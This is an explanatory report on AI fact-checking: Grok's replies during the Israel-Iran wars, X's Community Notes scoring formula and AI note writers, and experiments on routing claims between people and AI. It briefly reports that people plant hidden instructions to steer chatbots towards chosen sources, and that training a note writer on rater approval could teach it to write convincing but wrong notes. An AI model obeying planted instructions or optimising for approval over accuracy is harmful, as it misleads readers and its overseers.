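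Automation is now moving into the research too. Mike Caulfield, who has taught students to check facts for some 15 years, published *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026) on 23 November. Caulfield had built an AI agent, tuned it on a couple of hundred examples and left it overnight to investigate 82 photographs from X, which it had nearly finished by morning. One picture supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying a video game together. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that this edition would not be in shops until June 2005. Few human checkers would have thought to check the release date. An earlier tool of Caulfield's was good with text but, in Caulfield's words, "a bit iffy on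 images", so this result is a sign that the technology has improved quickly.

The title of Caulfield's essay overstates its argument. He writes that the agent's work still "requires human validation", and predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising batches of checks done by AI. If someone reviews each check before publication, that is assisted fact-checking, in which the person approves checks instead of researching them. The essay gives no error rate, and Caulfield was judging his own tool. At ten minutes a photograph, one person would need nearly 14 hours to review 82 checks carefully, and would be strongly tempted to approve them faster.

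### Wars and breaking news

Caulfield's agent could draw on older fact-checks for many of its photographs. No such fact-checks exist in the first hours of a war, and bots have done badly then. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts that Grok wrote between 12 and 15 June 2025 about the conflict. One AI-generated video, said to show the ruins of Tel Aviv's airport, had over 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under the video 353 times and got 312 replies.

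Grok's replies contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Some called the video fake, some said the damage was real, and others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Some cited the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the picture, but the only words there were "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of the replies said that it showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Afterwards, Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although a few replies still treated the video as real.

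Grok wrote a new verdict on the video for each reader, so two people who asked the same question could come away with opposite beliefs without knowing that their answers differed. An editor's mistake would have appeared in a single article, which everyone could criticise and the editor could then correct. Grok's verdicts still conflict at times. In the data that Wack and Warren collected in early 2026, 233 posts received both a "true" and a "false" verdict, which is at least 5% of the posts with more than one definite answer.

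Better search would not have prevented all of these errors. In another case from June 2025, a fake video showed buildings in Tel Aviv collapsing after an Iranian strike. Grok judged it real and cited accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN as support. Iran really had attacked Israel, but none of the reports was about the video. Grok treated evidence that such a scene was plausible as evidence that it had happened. It was more careful with an unsupported rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In over 170 replies, it consistently answered that it could not verify this.

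Grok made the same kind of error in the next war, but it also gave better answers. X users turned to it again when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material, but at other times answered correctly with the help of professional fact-checks. One of Grok's sources was Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service that ASL19 runs. Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on the day before the attack, 147 times on the first day of the war, 214 times on the second, and 560 times in 17 languages by the ceasefire on 8 April.

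Many of those replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed 160 children and five staff. Some posts claimed that the footage came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced the key videos to the school, and Grok relayed this finding to people who doubted them. Grok was useful here because it could confirm true information that readers might otherwise have rejected. But ASL19 looked only at replies that mentioned its own service, so its study can't measure how often Grok was wrong about the war.

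Bots can also wrongly discredit accurate reporting. In October 2025, the American news channel MSNBC broadcast footage of a protest, and Grok wrongly dated it to 2017. According to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"*, Grok had relied on a proposed Community Note that volunteers had not approved. The error took two days to correct, and in the meantime MSNBC was accused of faking the news.

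### Who controls the sources?

The protest error was accidental, but anyone who knows which sources a bot trusts could cause one on purpose. A note, a website or a few hundred posts may be enough if nobody else has written about the subject yet. ASL19 warns that people already plant content and hidden instructions to steer chatbots towards particular sources. A planted source can fool a human checker too, but fooling a popular bot spreads the error further than fooling one newsroom, because it reaches everyone who asks the bot about the claim.

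xAI has more power over Grok than any outsider because it can change Grok's instructions or sources overnight, and users would see only that the answers were different. DFRLab lists earlier episodes in which Grok brought up the persecution of white people unprompted and expressed scepticism about the Holocaust, along with answers that may have reflected xAI's own views. In the February version of the study by Renault and colleagues, however, Grok and Perplexity both rated posts by Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than other posts. One would not expect this if Musk, a prominent supporter of Donald Trump in 2024, had tuned Grok to protect those accounts. An average over thousands of posts could still hide special treatment of a few subjects that matter to Grok's owner.

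Owners can use the same power to fix mistakes. Google told NPR that it had already updated some of the answers that failed in the August test. Such updates help later users but make the systems hard to audit, because a researcher who repeats the test a month later is testing a changed system. Readers of a chatbot's verdict also normally have no way to learn that the answer has changed since they read it, unlike readers of a fact-checking organisation with a published corrections policy.

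The bots' best answers in both wars depended on volunteers who had written a note or professionals who had traced a video. Some evidence suggests that the bots are drawing people away from some of that work. The news site Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok arrived on X, the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings were all significantly lower than projected. Another change at the same time could explain the difference, and Bobek and colleagues found no sign that posts with more questions to Grok were less likely to get a helpful note. Professional organisations may be keeping their work from the bots unintentionally. In a recent survey that ASL19 cites, 14.6% of them blocked the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, and another 22.6% did not know whether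 they did.

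## Who decides when AI writes the notes and volunteers rate them?

Grok posts its verdicts on X without anyone's approval. AI also writes Community Notes there, but ordinary readers see one of those notes only if volunteers have rated it well enough. X uses a formula to decide from the ratings whether to show a note, so the volunteers' power depends on how that formula works and on which notes they get to rate.

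### How ratings become a decision

X began the programme in January 2021 as a small American trial called Birdwatch, and in November 2022 it started putting successful notes under posts. Volunteers begin by rating other people's notes and can write their own once they have a good record. They rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0.

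If a simple majority were enough, the larger political camp on X could put notes under its opponents' posts at will. The software therefore looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, an approach known as bridging. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

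The overall mean reflects how favourably people rate notes in general, and the rater term reflects how generously one volunteer rates them. The product at the end captures political taste, raising the prediction when the rater and the note lean the same way and lowering it when they lean opposite ways. The note term captures any appeal that the other terms don't account for, and it serves as the note's helpfulness score. X publishes the note if this score passes a threshold.

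The software has no information about the volunteers' politics. It searches for the numbers, including one for each rater's viewpoint, that best reproduce the ratings people have already given. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that these viewpoints closely match politics, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above.

Suppose three people write notes under the politician's post that "inflation reached 9% last month". To keep the sums easy, assume the overall mean is 0.5 and every rater term is 0. Opposition supporters have a viewpoint of −1 and government supporters +1.

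| Invented note | Opposition supporters' average rating | Government supporters' average rating | Note viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that 9% is the rise over a year | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Explains this and criticises the government mildly | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mostly attacks the government | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

For the note that attacks the government, the formula predicts a rating of 0.5 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 from opposition supporters and 0.5 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 from government supporters. Political taste explains the ratings completely, so the note term is zero. In this simplified version, the note term would still be zero if 90 opposition supporters and ten government supporters had rated the note, even though 90% of the raters would have found it helpful.

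The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true. X assumes that people with opposite politics will seldom both approve a false note. But if government supporters reject an accurate note because they dislike the figure in it, that note gets the same score as the attack.

The number of ratings matters too. Li and Bakker explain that the software pulls every note term towards zero with a fixed penalty, which a few ratings can't overcome. A simplified version for a note that deserves 0.5 would be:

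score = 0.5 × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 5)

The penalty strength of 5 is an invented value. The note scores 0.25 with five ratings and 0.45 with 45. If the threshold were 0.4, X would keep the note hidden with five ratings and publish it with 45.

In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before the software can mark it "helpful" and about five before it can mark it "not helpful". All other notes stay in "needs more ratings", a misleading name because some of them already have dozens. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the US think tank R Street Institute, explains that the software also holds a note there if the early ratings split sharply along political lines. DiResta and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, put the share of notes in this category at 88%.

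### The case for letting AI write

Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed in 2025 that people and AI should both write notes while only people rate them. They argued that readers' trust in a note depends on who evaluated it rather than who drafted it. If so, X can automate the research and drafting, which take volunteers the most effort, without losing that trust. AI could cover obscure claims that no volunteer has time for, and people would still write notes about breaking news or subjects they know well.

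Li and colleagues also wanted to train the AI on volunteers' ratings. One model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would respond to a draft, and the software would calculate the note term those ratings would produce. Training would reward the writing model for drafts with a higher note term. This could teach the model to write neutrally and cite sources that both sides accept, but they acknowledge that it could also teach the model to write convincing notes that are wrong. To help volunteers spot such notes, they suggested having one AI attack a note and another defend it, with the volunteer as judge.

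They also worried that human writers might lose interest and that raters would have too much to read. When X announced the plan in July 2025, Indicator had similarly objected that many notes were already waiting for ratings, so more notes would not fix the programme's main problem.

### Entry tests, feeds and quotas

X admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. Anyone can build one if they have a verified email address, a phone number and an X account that doesn't already belong to a contributor. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They all work on Community Notes for SpaceXAI, the company that runs X.

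Before volunteers see anything, the AI writer has to pass three tests on its 50 most recent notes:

- **Links:** at least 95% of the notes must have links that open.
- **Abuse:** a classifier must clear at least 98% of the notes of harassment and abuse.
- **Relevance and tone:** a model trained on past ratings scores how well each note addresses the claim without giving an opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of past helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

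None of these tests checks whether a note is true or whether the linked page supports it. They also stop few developers. Of the 65 accounts that had started the tests by June 2026, 32 went on to submit notes for rating and only five failed on relevance and tone. The rest either gave up before reaching 50 notes or passed but never submitted a note to volunteers.

Human volunteers can write notes on any post on X, while an AI writer chooses from feeds of posts that users have questioned. Users do this directly, by pressing a button to request a note, or indirectly, for example by asking Grok whether the post is true.

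| Feed | Posts a day | Median age of posts on arrival | Share of posts with a helpful human note that the feed includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

A post can enter the XXL feed on the basis of one indirect signal, and it moves into the smaller feeds as more people ask about it. New AI writers see only the Small feed, where notes are most likely to succeed but many readers have already seen the posts. To see more posts, a writer needs at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5% and a rejection rate of no more than 10%. For access to the XXL feed, the writer's helpful notes must also outnumber its rejected ones by at least 100 over the past 90 days.

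The hit rate also controls how many notes a writer may submit:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) ÷ (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

X calculates the hit rate over 14 days and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so a writer isn't penalized because few people saw a post. A writer with 30 helpful notes, 10 rejected ones and 160 undecided ones that count has a hit rate of (30 − 10) ÷ 200, or 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. With 45 helpful, 5 rejected and 150 undecided notes, the hit rate doubles to 20% and the quota rises tenfold to 500 a day, the maximum. X also limits the effect of sudden changes. A writer drops to two notes a day if volunteers rejected at least eight of its last ten decided notes, and it normally can't exceed five times its recent daily average.

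Few people would meet this standard. Among human notes counted the same way, 10.4% are helpful and 9.0% are rejected, and the difference gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record would probably get the minimum quota of five notes a day.

But the quota rewards approval rather than accuracy. Suppose an AI writer submits only accurate notes on disputed elections, and the raters deadlock on every one. Each note counts as undecided once it has ten ratings, so the hit rate is zero and the quota falls to the minimum. Developers who want a bigger quota therefore have good reason to steer their software towards notes on fake videos and scams.

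### How X's own writer works

The largest AI note writer, the Community Writer, belongs to X itself. It has to pass the same tests and keep to the same quotas as the others, and volunteers rate its notes in the same way.

The software first chooses which posts to work on. A model estimates each post's chance of getting a helpful note, based on its content, its author's history and the attention it is attracting. The software works on every post in the Small feed but only 17.1% of those in the XXL feed. It tends to skip posts that too few people will see, because a note on them would never collect ten ratings.

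Two versions of Grok then research the post on the web and on X. One has had extra training on notes that volunteers found helpful, much as Li and colleagues had proposed. Either model can produce no note if the post needs no correction or if the model can't find good sources. Otherwise it drafts up to three notes, and the model from the entry test picks the best.

The draft then goes through filters. One predicts whether volunteers would find it helpful, and another compares it with the writer's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures. For posts with pictures or video, a further filter examines screenshots of the post and of the linked pages. If a draft says that a picture is old, for example, the linked page has to contain exactly that picture. This check on evidence is much stricter than anything in the entry tests.

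After a note is submitted, the software checks its ratings every 60 seconds and deletes it if it seems unlikely to succeed, in some cases after only three ratings. This saves volunteers from reading notes that are likely to fail, but it also means the software can delete a note based on three early ratings and a prediction, before anyone else has judged it.

Over four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000. The software discarded the rest, about five out of six drafts, before any volunteer could see them. Volunteers' ratings gave helpful status to about 3,600 of the submitted notes.

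Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer wrote 41% of all notes proposed on X that month and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using only 22% of the ratings. Early deletion partly explains the low share of ratings, because a deleted note stops collecting them. When someone else proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted.

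No human proposed a note for 42% of the posts that had a helpful one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that volunteers saw the AI's note, liked it and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some posts, but others might never have attracted a human writer. Another 30% of the posts had no proposal from an AI, so people were still covering claims that the software missed or avoided.

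The number of helpful notes a day rose by 86% in the year after X began allowing AI writers. A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused all of this growth. However, R Street Institute found that people kept writing between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026, so at that stage AI notes were probably adding to human notes rather than replacing them.

### Do volunteers prefer notes written by AI?

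Published success rates for AI notes range from well below the human rate to twice as high.

| What the figures measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker: share with helpful status, on the same posts | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Li and Bakker: the same, using only volunteers who rated every note on a post | 2.40% | 1.89% |
| R Street Institute: share with helpful status, across X | 18.0% | 8.9% |
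| R Street Institute: helpful notes as a share of all notes with a final result | 88.8% | 68.5% |

Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The AI notes did worse on the raw figures, but they had a later start because X showed a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at once. Where a post had both kinds of note, the human one came first 66% of the time. The median AI note got 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note, and the formula's penalty lowers the score of a note with few ratings.

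To get round this, Li and Bakker compared individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. They then recalculated the helpfulness scores using only volunteers who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still scored higher, averaging 0.21 against 0.18. But this left so few ratings per note that hardly any notes reached helpful status, and the difference between 2.40% and 1.89% could easily be chance. Volunteers seem to have liked these AI notes somewhat better, at least those not on the political right. Li and Bakker were testing their own software, though they published its code and the steps it follows.

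R Street Institute studied 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts, and all human notes, from September 2025 to March 2026. It found that AI notes had a much higher success rate than human notes, largely because its human comparison group differed from Li and Bakker's. It included the many notes people write on posts that hardly anyone sees, whereas Li and Bakker counted human notes only on posts that users had flagged and their AI had chosen. That probably explains why the human success rate was twice as high in their study.

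The 88.8% is even harder to interpret because it excludes the 71.5% of AI notes that were still undecided. Some of those had too few ratings, but others had plenty and split raters along political lines. A writer whose political notes always remain undecided could still score 100% on this measure.

A writer's success rate also depends on whether deleted notes are counted. If a writer proposes 100 notes, deletes 50 that are doing badly and gets helpful status for nine, its success rate is 9% with the deleted notes and 18% without them. R Street Institute doesn't explain how it treated deleted notes. DiResta and Mantzarlis counted them for X's own accounts and found a success rate of about 9%. Other leading AI writers did about as well, and some of the most prolific human writers did better.

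Rating AI notes is a good use of volunteers' time. R Street Institute counted 304 ratings for each AI note that reached helpful status, compared with 908 for each human note. Volunteers' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one, a reason they gave in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings for AI notes and 42.4% of those for human notes. For example, one AI writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character but didn't recognize that the post was a joke.

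Volunteers also caught some plain errors. According to *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), from the journalism magazine CJR, an AI wrote in a note about a September 2025 incident that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021. The raters kept the note from appearing. They also never approved the AI-written note that wrongly dated MSNBC's protest footage to 2017, the one Grok later relied on. However, contributors can see proposed notes, and screenshots of this one spread anyway. Senator Ted Cruz posted the false claim based on them, then deleted the post.

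### Does the power lie with the raters or with X?

Miller and colleagues call human contributors the "core and ultimate authority" of the programme, which is a defensible claim. Neither X's staff nor its AI can simply declare a note helpful. The scoring formula and the ratings are public, so an outsider who suspects X of favouring its own notes can rerun the scoring. Anyone can also inspect the Community Writer's code.

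Outsiders learned only recently how much of Community Notes X writes itself. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, found that a single AI account had published 1,143 notes since September 2025, more than any other contributor. By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes, and Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026) described the people behind such accounts as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. X's engineers then published their paper and code, which showed that X itself ran most of the writing. DiResta and Mantzarlis counted six accounts using the Community Writer. In September 2026, these accounts produced more than 90% of AI notes and 55% of all notes with helpful status.

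This also weakens an argument R Street Institute made against state AI laws. The institute said such laws would burden the individuals and small developers who ran the most productive AI writers, although it admitted that it couldn't tell who ran them.

X's engineers can use Grok and search X for free, whereas outside developers have to pay for both. Few volunteers could afford to draft 240,000 notes in a month and discard most of them. DiResta and Mantzarlis conclude that X created the programme to give its users power over how misinformation is handled, and has since taken much of that power back.

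Both accounts are right about different decisions. Raters can veto the publication of any note, including those by X's Community Writer. But they have no say over which posts the Community Writer examines, which sources it prioritizes or which drafts it discards. If it doesn't write a note on a false post, they can write one themselves, and many do. Still, X has far more influence than it had when thousands of volunteers wrote the notes, because it now writes most of the successful ones, chooses the formula and sets the quotas for its competitors.

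None of this shows that X has slanted the notes. Software trained to please raters on both sides would have trouble getting openly partisan notes approved. Bias would be easier to hide in the posts it doesn't write notes for, such as false posts by X's owner or his allies. To test for that, researchers would need to see the posts the Community Writer skipped and the drafts it rejected, as well as the notes it submitted.

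### When the evidence is clear and the raters still disagree

A false rumour about the June 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary shows how the veto can fail. The Associated Press published a vote count update in two parts, 60 seconds apart. The first added about 24,000 votes for a group of candidates that included the incumbent, Karen Bass, but none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative. The second added 21,870 votes for Pratt, far more than the 12,850 that Bass had gained. Someone took a screenshot between the two parts, and posts claiming fraud spread across X.

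In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 proposed notes on 29 of these posts, which together had about 25 million views. None of the 60 notes reached helpful status, although 51 corrected the rumour and cited sources such as the county's official results. AI had written 13 of the notes. The US attorney in Los Angeles, who worked for the Trump administration, had also checked the records and called the claim false.

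More ratings would probably not have helped, because most of the notes already had plenty. If people on one side reject a correction regardless of its sources, the formula attributes their disagreement with the other side to viewpoint and leaves the note term close to zero. More AI writers would not have helped much either, since there were already enough accurate notes.

The same rule also blocked bad notes, including the eight of the 60 that defended the rumour. It also blocked an early note from another X tool, in which AI drafts a text for experienced volunteers to edit. That note confirmed that the screenshot was real but did not identify the claim as false. If X lowered the threshold to let through the 51 good notes, some bad notes might get through in other cases.

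The problem extended beyond Los Angeles. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard looked at posts on X with false claims about the midterm elections and found no note on 93.1% of them. At least four such claims came from Elon Musk, and none of those had a note. The figures don't show whether nobody proposed notes on these posts, too few people rated them or the raters couldn't agree, and X would need a different remedy in each case.

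DiResta also built an AI that drafts notes on election rumours. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), she explains that many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and that election officials often answer rumours on Facebook or X, which her software can't freely read. Every note needs a source with a web address, so a note may have to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes what an official has already said. DiResta approves each note before submitting it, and volunteers must then accept it before readers see it. Her review can catch mistakes in a draft, but it can't resolve disagreements among the volunteers.

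### Can a small group tip the result?

A note needs support from both sides, so suppressing one is easier than getting one published. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the British election of 2024. They targeted notes on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. They rated 97% of the corrective notes unhelpful and often added their own notes arguing that the post needed no correction. An unusually high share of the notes they targeted later lost helpful status.

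Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts, and some of their objections were reasonable. Other volunteers were also rating the notes, so the five accounts may not have made them disappear on their own. But the case is a warning for any system in which a few dozen ratings can determine what millions of people see. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) reports that coordinated raters could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings, and that X has since changed its algorithm to make this harder.

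### Would it help to bring professionals back?

Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed 29 fact-checkers, most of whom wanted to keep Community Notes and add professionals to it. One called the programme "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Some already watched it for early signs that a claim was spreading. Many suggested dividing the work by how difficult and harmful a claim is, which Bozkurt and colleagues developed into a three-part model.

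Users would flag posts, and AI would decide where to send each one. Volunteers would write short notes, with help from AI, on simple claims such as an old picture presented as new, a quotation with the wrong name on it or a claim that a professional has already checked. Professional fact-checkers, also using AI tools, would investigate complex claims and those that could do serious harm. Volunteers could pass a claim on to the professionals if it turned out to be harder to check than it looked.

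Under this plan, a volunteer could write a note within minutes explaining that the 9% inflation figure covers a whole year. A claim that officials had falsified the figure would go to a professional, who could question the statistics office. That seems a sensible use of scarce expertise, but it gives the sorting software a lot of influence, because a dangerous claim misclassified as simple might never reach an expert. The plan would also need money from the platforms, some of which would go to the fact-checkers who support it.

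AI writers appeared on X only as the interviews were ending, so the fact-checkers' views on AI notes were mostly predictions based on their experience with other AI tools. The fact-checkers could not have known that X would become the main author.

Nobody has yet tested the model on a platform, and it leaves open the difficult choice of whether X should display professional fact-checkers' verdicts when its raters can't agree. In Los Angeles, professionals investigated the rumour and published corrections, but X's raters still couldn't agree on a note. Sending such claims to professionals would change what readers see only if X displayed the verdicts anyway. X would then be publishing corrections on the authority of experts whom many of its users distrust, which it set up Community Notes to avoid.

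## Does adding a human make verdicts more accurate?

People who want a human in the loop usually expect that person to catch the software's mistakes. Experiments on this can seem to contradict one another, often because they make different comparisons. Researchers can compare a person who has AI help with a person working alone, with the AI working alone, or with whichever of those two is more accurate.

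### Better than whom?

Two experiments with the same design show how much the choice matters. In both, people saw an AI's prediction and then gave their own answer. The accuracy figures come from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Compared with person | Compared with AI | Compared with the better of the two |
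|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points | +9 points |

For the hotel reviews, people were much more accurate with AI than without it, but the AI was more accurate on its own than with people. A newsroom that already has fact-checkers and is deciding whether to buy software needs to compare the team with a person alone. If a company already has the software and is deciding whether someone should approve its verdicts, it needs to compare the team with the AI alone. The team is the most accurate option only if it beats both.

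Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put different tasks on one scale they used Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ typical spread of scores

People working with AI outperformed people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64, but did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (−0.23). When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (0.46), but when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the AI.

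Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI and are now mainly of historical interest, but the same researchers found a similar pattern with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, nearly all of them different from the earlier ones. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents also chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

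Neither average is specific to fact-checking, but they suggest that giving someone a machine's answer and asking them for the final decision is a poor way to combine the two, at least when the machine is better at the task. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, although other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

### Sending the doubtful claims to people

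One way to divide the work is to have software settle the claims for which its confidence is high and send the rest to people. This is often called confidence-based routing.

Suppose an AI checks 1,000 claims. It gives high-confidence verdicts on 700, of which 95% are correct, and low-confidence verdicts on the other 300, of which 65% are correct. Having a person decide those 300 instead raises overall accuracy only if the person gets more than 65% of them right.

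| Who decides the 300 doubtful claims | Right among the 700 | Right among the 300 | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 665 | 195 | 86% |
| People working independently, who are right 80% of the time | 665 | 240 | 90.5% |
| The same people after seeing the AI's answer, which pulls them down to 70% | 665 | 210 | 87.5% |

The gain over the AI alone follows a simple rule:

gain = share of claims sent to people × (people's accuracy on those claims − the AI's accuracy on them)

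For the independent people, the gain is 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.65), or 4.5 percentage points. They only need to be more accurate than the AI on the claims where it is weak. If they instead checked all 1,000 claims and were right on 80%, overall accuracy would be 80%, below the AI's 86%. Seeing the AI's answer removes two thirds of the gain, and if it lowered their accuracy on the claims they check below 65%, involving them would make the verdicts less accurate.

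No reviewer sees the 700 confident verdicts, so this arrangement is fully automated for most claims. The AI is wrong on 35 of the 700, and those errors reach readers uncorrected.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. They had each sentence rated for accuracy and compared every rating with one from a group of especially reliable raters. Their AI checker made 50 attempts at each sentence, each time breaking it into claims, searching the web, picking out quotations and giving a rating. Its answer was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that rating.

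The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual members of the public, recruited online, were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

That gain of 1.6 points matches the rule, since the 280 sentences were about 15% of the set and people were 10.8 points better on them. The gain may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the result. A cut-off chosen in advance might have done less well.

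### What should the reviewer see?

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. They ran ten experiments at the same time, each with a different group of about 72 participants on average. One group had no help. Eight groups each saw a different selection from the AI's search results, chosen evidence, reasoning, ratings and confidence. The last group saw two AI arguments, one for each side.

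The main danger was over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong and the reviewer would have judged better alone. A reviewer who accepts a wrong verdict hasn't necessarily over-relied, because they might have made the same mistake without the AI. So, for the sentences the AI got wrong, the researchers compared people who had help with people who had none.

Showing people the search results and selected evidence, without any conclusion from the AI, was the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy on the difficult sentences. When the AI's hidden rating was right, people who saw the evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those without help. When the rating was wrong, the figures were 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance. The evidence did no harm even then, perhaps because an AI can find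 useful documents and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

Showing the AI's reasoning and ratings as well had a larger effect in both directions. People's accuracy rose to 86% when the AI was right but fell significantly below that of the unaided group when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A rating shown with the AI's confidence also misled people. A rating alone did not mislead them to a statistically significant degree, so labels may be more of a problem when something makes them look authoritative. Showing the two opposing arguments made no difference either way, and people may have ignored that much text.

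When the researchers repeated the evidence-only version with more people per sentence and sent them the low-confidence sentences, total accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round with the same pool of raters, the accuracy of unaided individuals on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them, and seeing everything, including the ratings and confidence, made them less accurate. Professional fact-checkers have far more practice than these raters, so help that works for beginners may do little for them.

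Other experiments support showing evidence before conclusions. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that 80 crowd workers relied too much on a language model when its explanation was wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) links AI explanations to poorer detection of AI errors. The reason it gives, which fits the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues, is that automating information gathering often helps people, whereas automating the decision makes it harder for them to notice errors or recover from them.

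But explanations are not always harmful. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict and two documents that opened with a click. Participants chose to use the verdict or do more research. They used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, and seeing an explanation as well made no significant difference. Few people in earlier research had followed links to sources, but 64% of these participants opened both documents for every claim, probably because the documents were on the same screen.

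This result is encouraging, but people still accepted more than a third of the AI's wrong verdicts, which is a lot. The study had no group working without AI, so we can't tell how many of those mistakes people would have made anyway. People may also have been unusually wary, because the AI was wrong on half of the claims.

### Other tasks and newer models

Jain later helped lead two studies that tried the same idea on a wider range of tasks, and both had less encouraging results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested more than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about facts, science, long texts and deception. On the 952 questions used to measure routing, the AI scored 68.9% and people's majority vote scored 49.9%. The best routing method scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone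 that could easily be chance.

Routing had little chance of improving accuracy, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In the invented example, choosing the 300 "doubtful" claims by the AI's confidence would be like picking them almost at random.

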